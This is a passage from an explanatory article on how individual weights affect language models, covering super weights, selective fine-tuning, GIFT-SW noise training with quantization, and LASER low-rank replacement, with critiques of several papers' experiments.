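The damaged model shifts probability towards common words and punctuation. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gives "cold" a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, the top prediction is "the", at 9.0%. In an example from Wesel (2025), *Language models are getting harder to kill*, the intact model completes "my favorite condiment is" with "mustard", while the damaged model completes it with punctuation marks, Greek letters and a Chinese character.

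Yu and colleagues found between one and six super weights in each of the other models they list, always in a down matrix. They say the super weights are always in early layers, but their list includes one in layer 24 of OLMo 7B.

In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026), Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag repeated the deletion in five models. Setting two weights to zero raised perplexity from 13 to 47,951 in OLMo 1B and from 9.6 to 42,024 in OLMo 7B. The larger model still scored 60.5% on ARC-Easy, down from 73.3%, so a multiple-choice test again understated the damage. Mistral 7B fell to chance on the same test after losing one weight, as did Llama 3 8B after losing three.

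Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the two largest weights in five other models and found no effect. They chose the weights by size instead of looking for the activation spikes that identify super weights, and Yu and colleagues had already found that most large weights are expendable. The test therefore can't establish their conclusion that some language models don't depend on super weights.

Something similar occurs in mixture-of-experts models, which divide each MLP into many "experts" and use only a few for each token. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that a very small number of experts are crucial in many of these models.

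### Training only the most sensitive weights

If a few weights matter so much, adjusting only those might seem an efficient way to teach a model a new task. Subramanian and colleagues tried this on OLMo 1B, which scored 60.7% on ARC-Easy before any further training:

| Weights trained | Score |
|---|---|
| 100 super weights | 25.3% |
| 4,096 super weights | 26.3% |
| 4,096 random positions in the down matrices | 64.2% |
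| A coordinated change to the down matrices (LoRA) | 68.8% |

LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, changes every weight in a matrix but restricts the change to a simple pattern with few adjustable numbers. Subramanian and colleagues say that LoRA works because it coordinates these changes, and that training the super weights failed because it changed important weights in isolation. But training randomly chosen weights in isolation raised the score, so isolation alone doesn't explain the failure.

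The size of the steps may be a better explanation. The optimizer changes each weight by a similar amount per step, whatever its importance, and all the runs used the same learning rate. The selected weights changed by 8% on average, which may be more than they can change without harming the model. A run with much smaller steps would test this. Until then, the experiment is better evidence of differences in sensitivity between weights than of a limit on training. The random-position result also comes from a single run.

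The paper also uses the label "super weight" more loosely than Yu and colleagues, who found no more than six in any model. One passage describes the trained positions as the largest weights, and another describes them as weights chosen by activation spikes. Either way, most of the 4,096 can't be super weights in the original sense.

### Putting noise only where it does little harm

Zhelnin and colleagues used uneven sensitivity in the opposite way. Their method, GIFT-SW, divides each matrix into 128 sensitive columns and the rest. It trains only the sensitive columns and adds fresh noise to the others at every step. A column counts as sensitive if rounding changes its weights a lot and the inputs it multiplies are large:

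sensitivity = largest rounding error in the column × largest input to the column

The standard deviation of the noise is half the gap between neighbouring rounded values. Evenly spread rounding errors would have a standard deviation of 0.29 times the gap, so the noise is about 1.7 times as large as the rounding error it simulates.

Llama 2 7B reached an average accuracy of 73.3% on six tests with this method, compared with 72.0% when Zhelnin and colleagues trained all the weights without noise. Noise in about 97% of the weights was evidently no obstacle to learning. They also rounded the less sensitive columns and trained the sensitive ones to make up for the damage:

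| Model | Not rounded | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 73.3% | 72.5% | 71.0% | 61.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 75.9% | 74.5% | 74.3% | 67.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.4% | 75.5% | 73.3% | 58.9% |

The sharp drop again comes between 3 and 2 bits. The sensitive columns stay in 16 bits, so the "2-bit" version of Llama 2 7B averages about 2.4 bits per weight. Zhelnin and colleagues could not confirm their hope that training with noise would also make a model more robust to later rounding.

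Training may make a model less sensitive to changes in its weights. In *Taming Sensitive Weights*, Wang and Yang (2025) fine-tune a model with noise to lower the curvature of the loss for its outlier weights, so that those weights need less special treatment in quantization.

### Removing most of a matrix can improve answers

Some large changes to the weights, such as some low-rank approximations, do little harm or even help. Any matrix is a sum of simple components, each of which maps one input direction to one output direction with a certain strength. A low-rank approximation keeps only the strongest components. For example, keeping one component of the matrix [3, 0; 0, 1] gives [3, 0; 0, 0].

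Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*, applied this to one matrix at a time, a method they call LASER. In the 6-billion-weight model GPT-J, the best single replacement raised accuracy on CounterFact, a test of factual knowledge, from 13.1% to 24.0%, while perplexity on ordinary text rose from 4.8 to at most 5.0. They chose the replacement using a fifth of the questions and measured accuracy on the rest, so a gain this large is unlikely to be due to a lucky choice.

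The gains were much smaller elsewhere. Llama 2 7B improved from 35.6% to 37.6% on the same test, and GPT-J did not improve on HotPotQA, which asks questions that combine several facts. Low-rank replacement helped mostly in the MLPs of later layers and did harm in early ones.

The facts GPT-J recovered were mostly rare in its training data. Before the change, it had often answered questions about them with a common word such as "the" or "of". When Sharma and colleagues kept only the weak components, the model gave common words or wrong answers of the right kind, such as another language when the question was about someone's mother tongue. They suggest that the weak and strong components push the model towards different answers, which partly cancel and leave a common word as the most likely output. This would explain why removing many components can help, but they don't know why training would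 leave this conflict in the later layers.

LASER shows that when a change to the weights has a particular structure, its size does not reliably predict its effect. Random noise of the same size would alter the strong components as well as the weak ones.

### Why noise and deletion give different answers

A model can be robust to noise in all its weights and yet fail when it loses one. Using the curvature formula and ignoring interactions between weights, the rise in loss is

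½ Σ curvature × (change in weight)²

Suppose a model has a billion ordinary weights, each with a curvature of 1 in arbitrary units, and one super weight of size 1 with a curvature of a million. Noise with σ = 0.005 raises the loss by 12,500 through the ordinary weights and by only 12.5 through the super weight. Setting the super weight to zero raises the loss by 500,000. The formula isn't accurate for such a large change, but the example shows why a noise experiment can miss a super weight entirely, since the noise changes that weight by only 0.5%.

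Finding a super weight, like finding the most harmful directions in weight space, takes a deliberate search. Deleting a single weight at random would almost never reveal one.

Filling the down matrix in layer 2 of Llama-7B with normally distributed noise erases the super weight along with every other weight in the matrix, and losing the super weight alone would be enough to ruin the model's text. Randomizing the gate matrix in such a layer could have a similar effect, because the large hidden value that the super weight multiplies depends on the gate. This would fit the earlier conjecture that noise in layer 1 of Llama 3.1 8B is so destructive because later layers lose an unusually long vector. An experimenter could test the conjecture by randomizing the matrix and then restoring the one enormous number in the residual stream. Any remaining damage would come from the loss of the other weights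 or from the noise itself.
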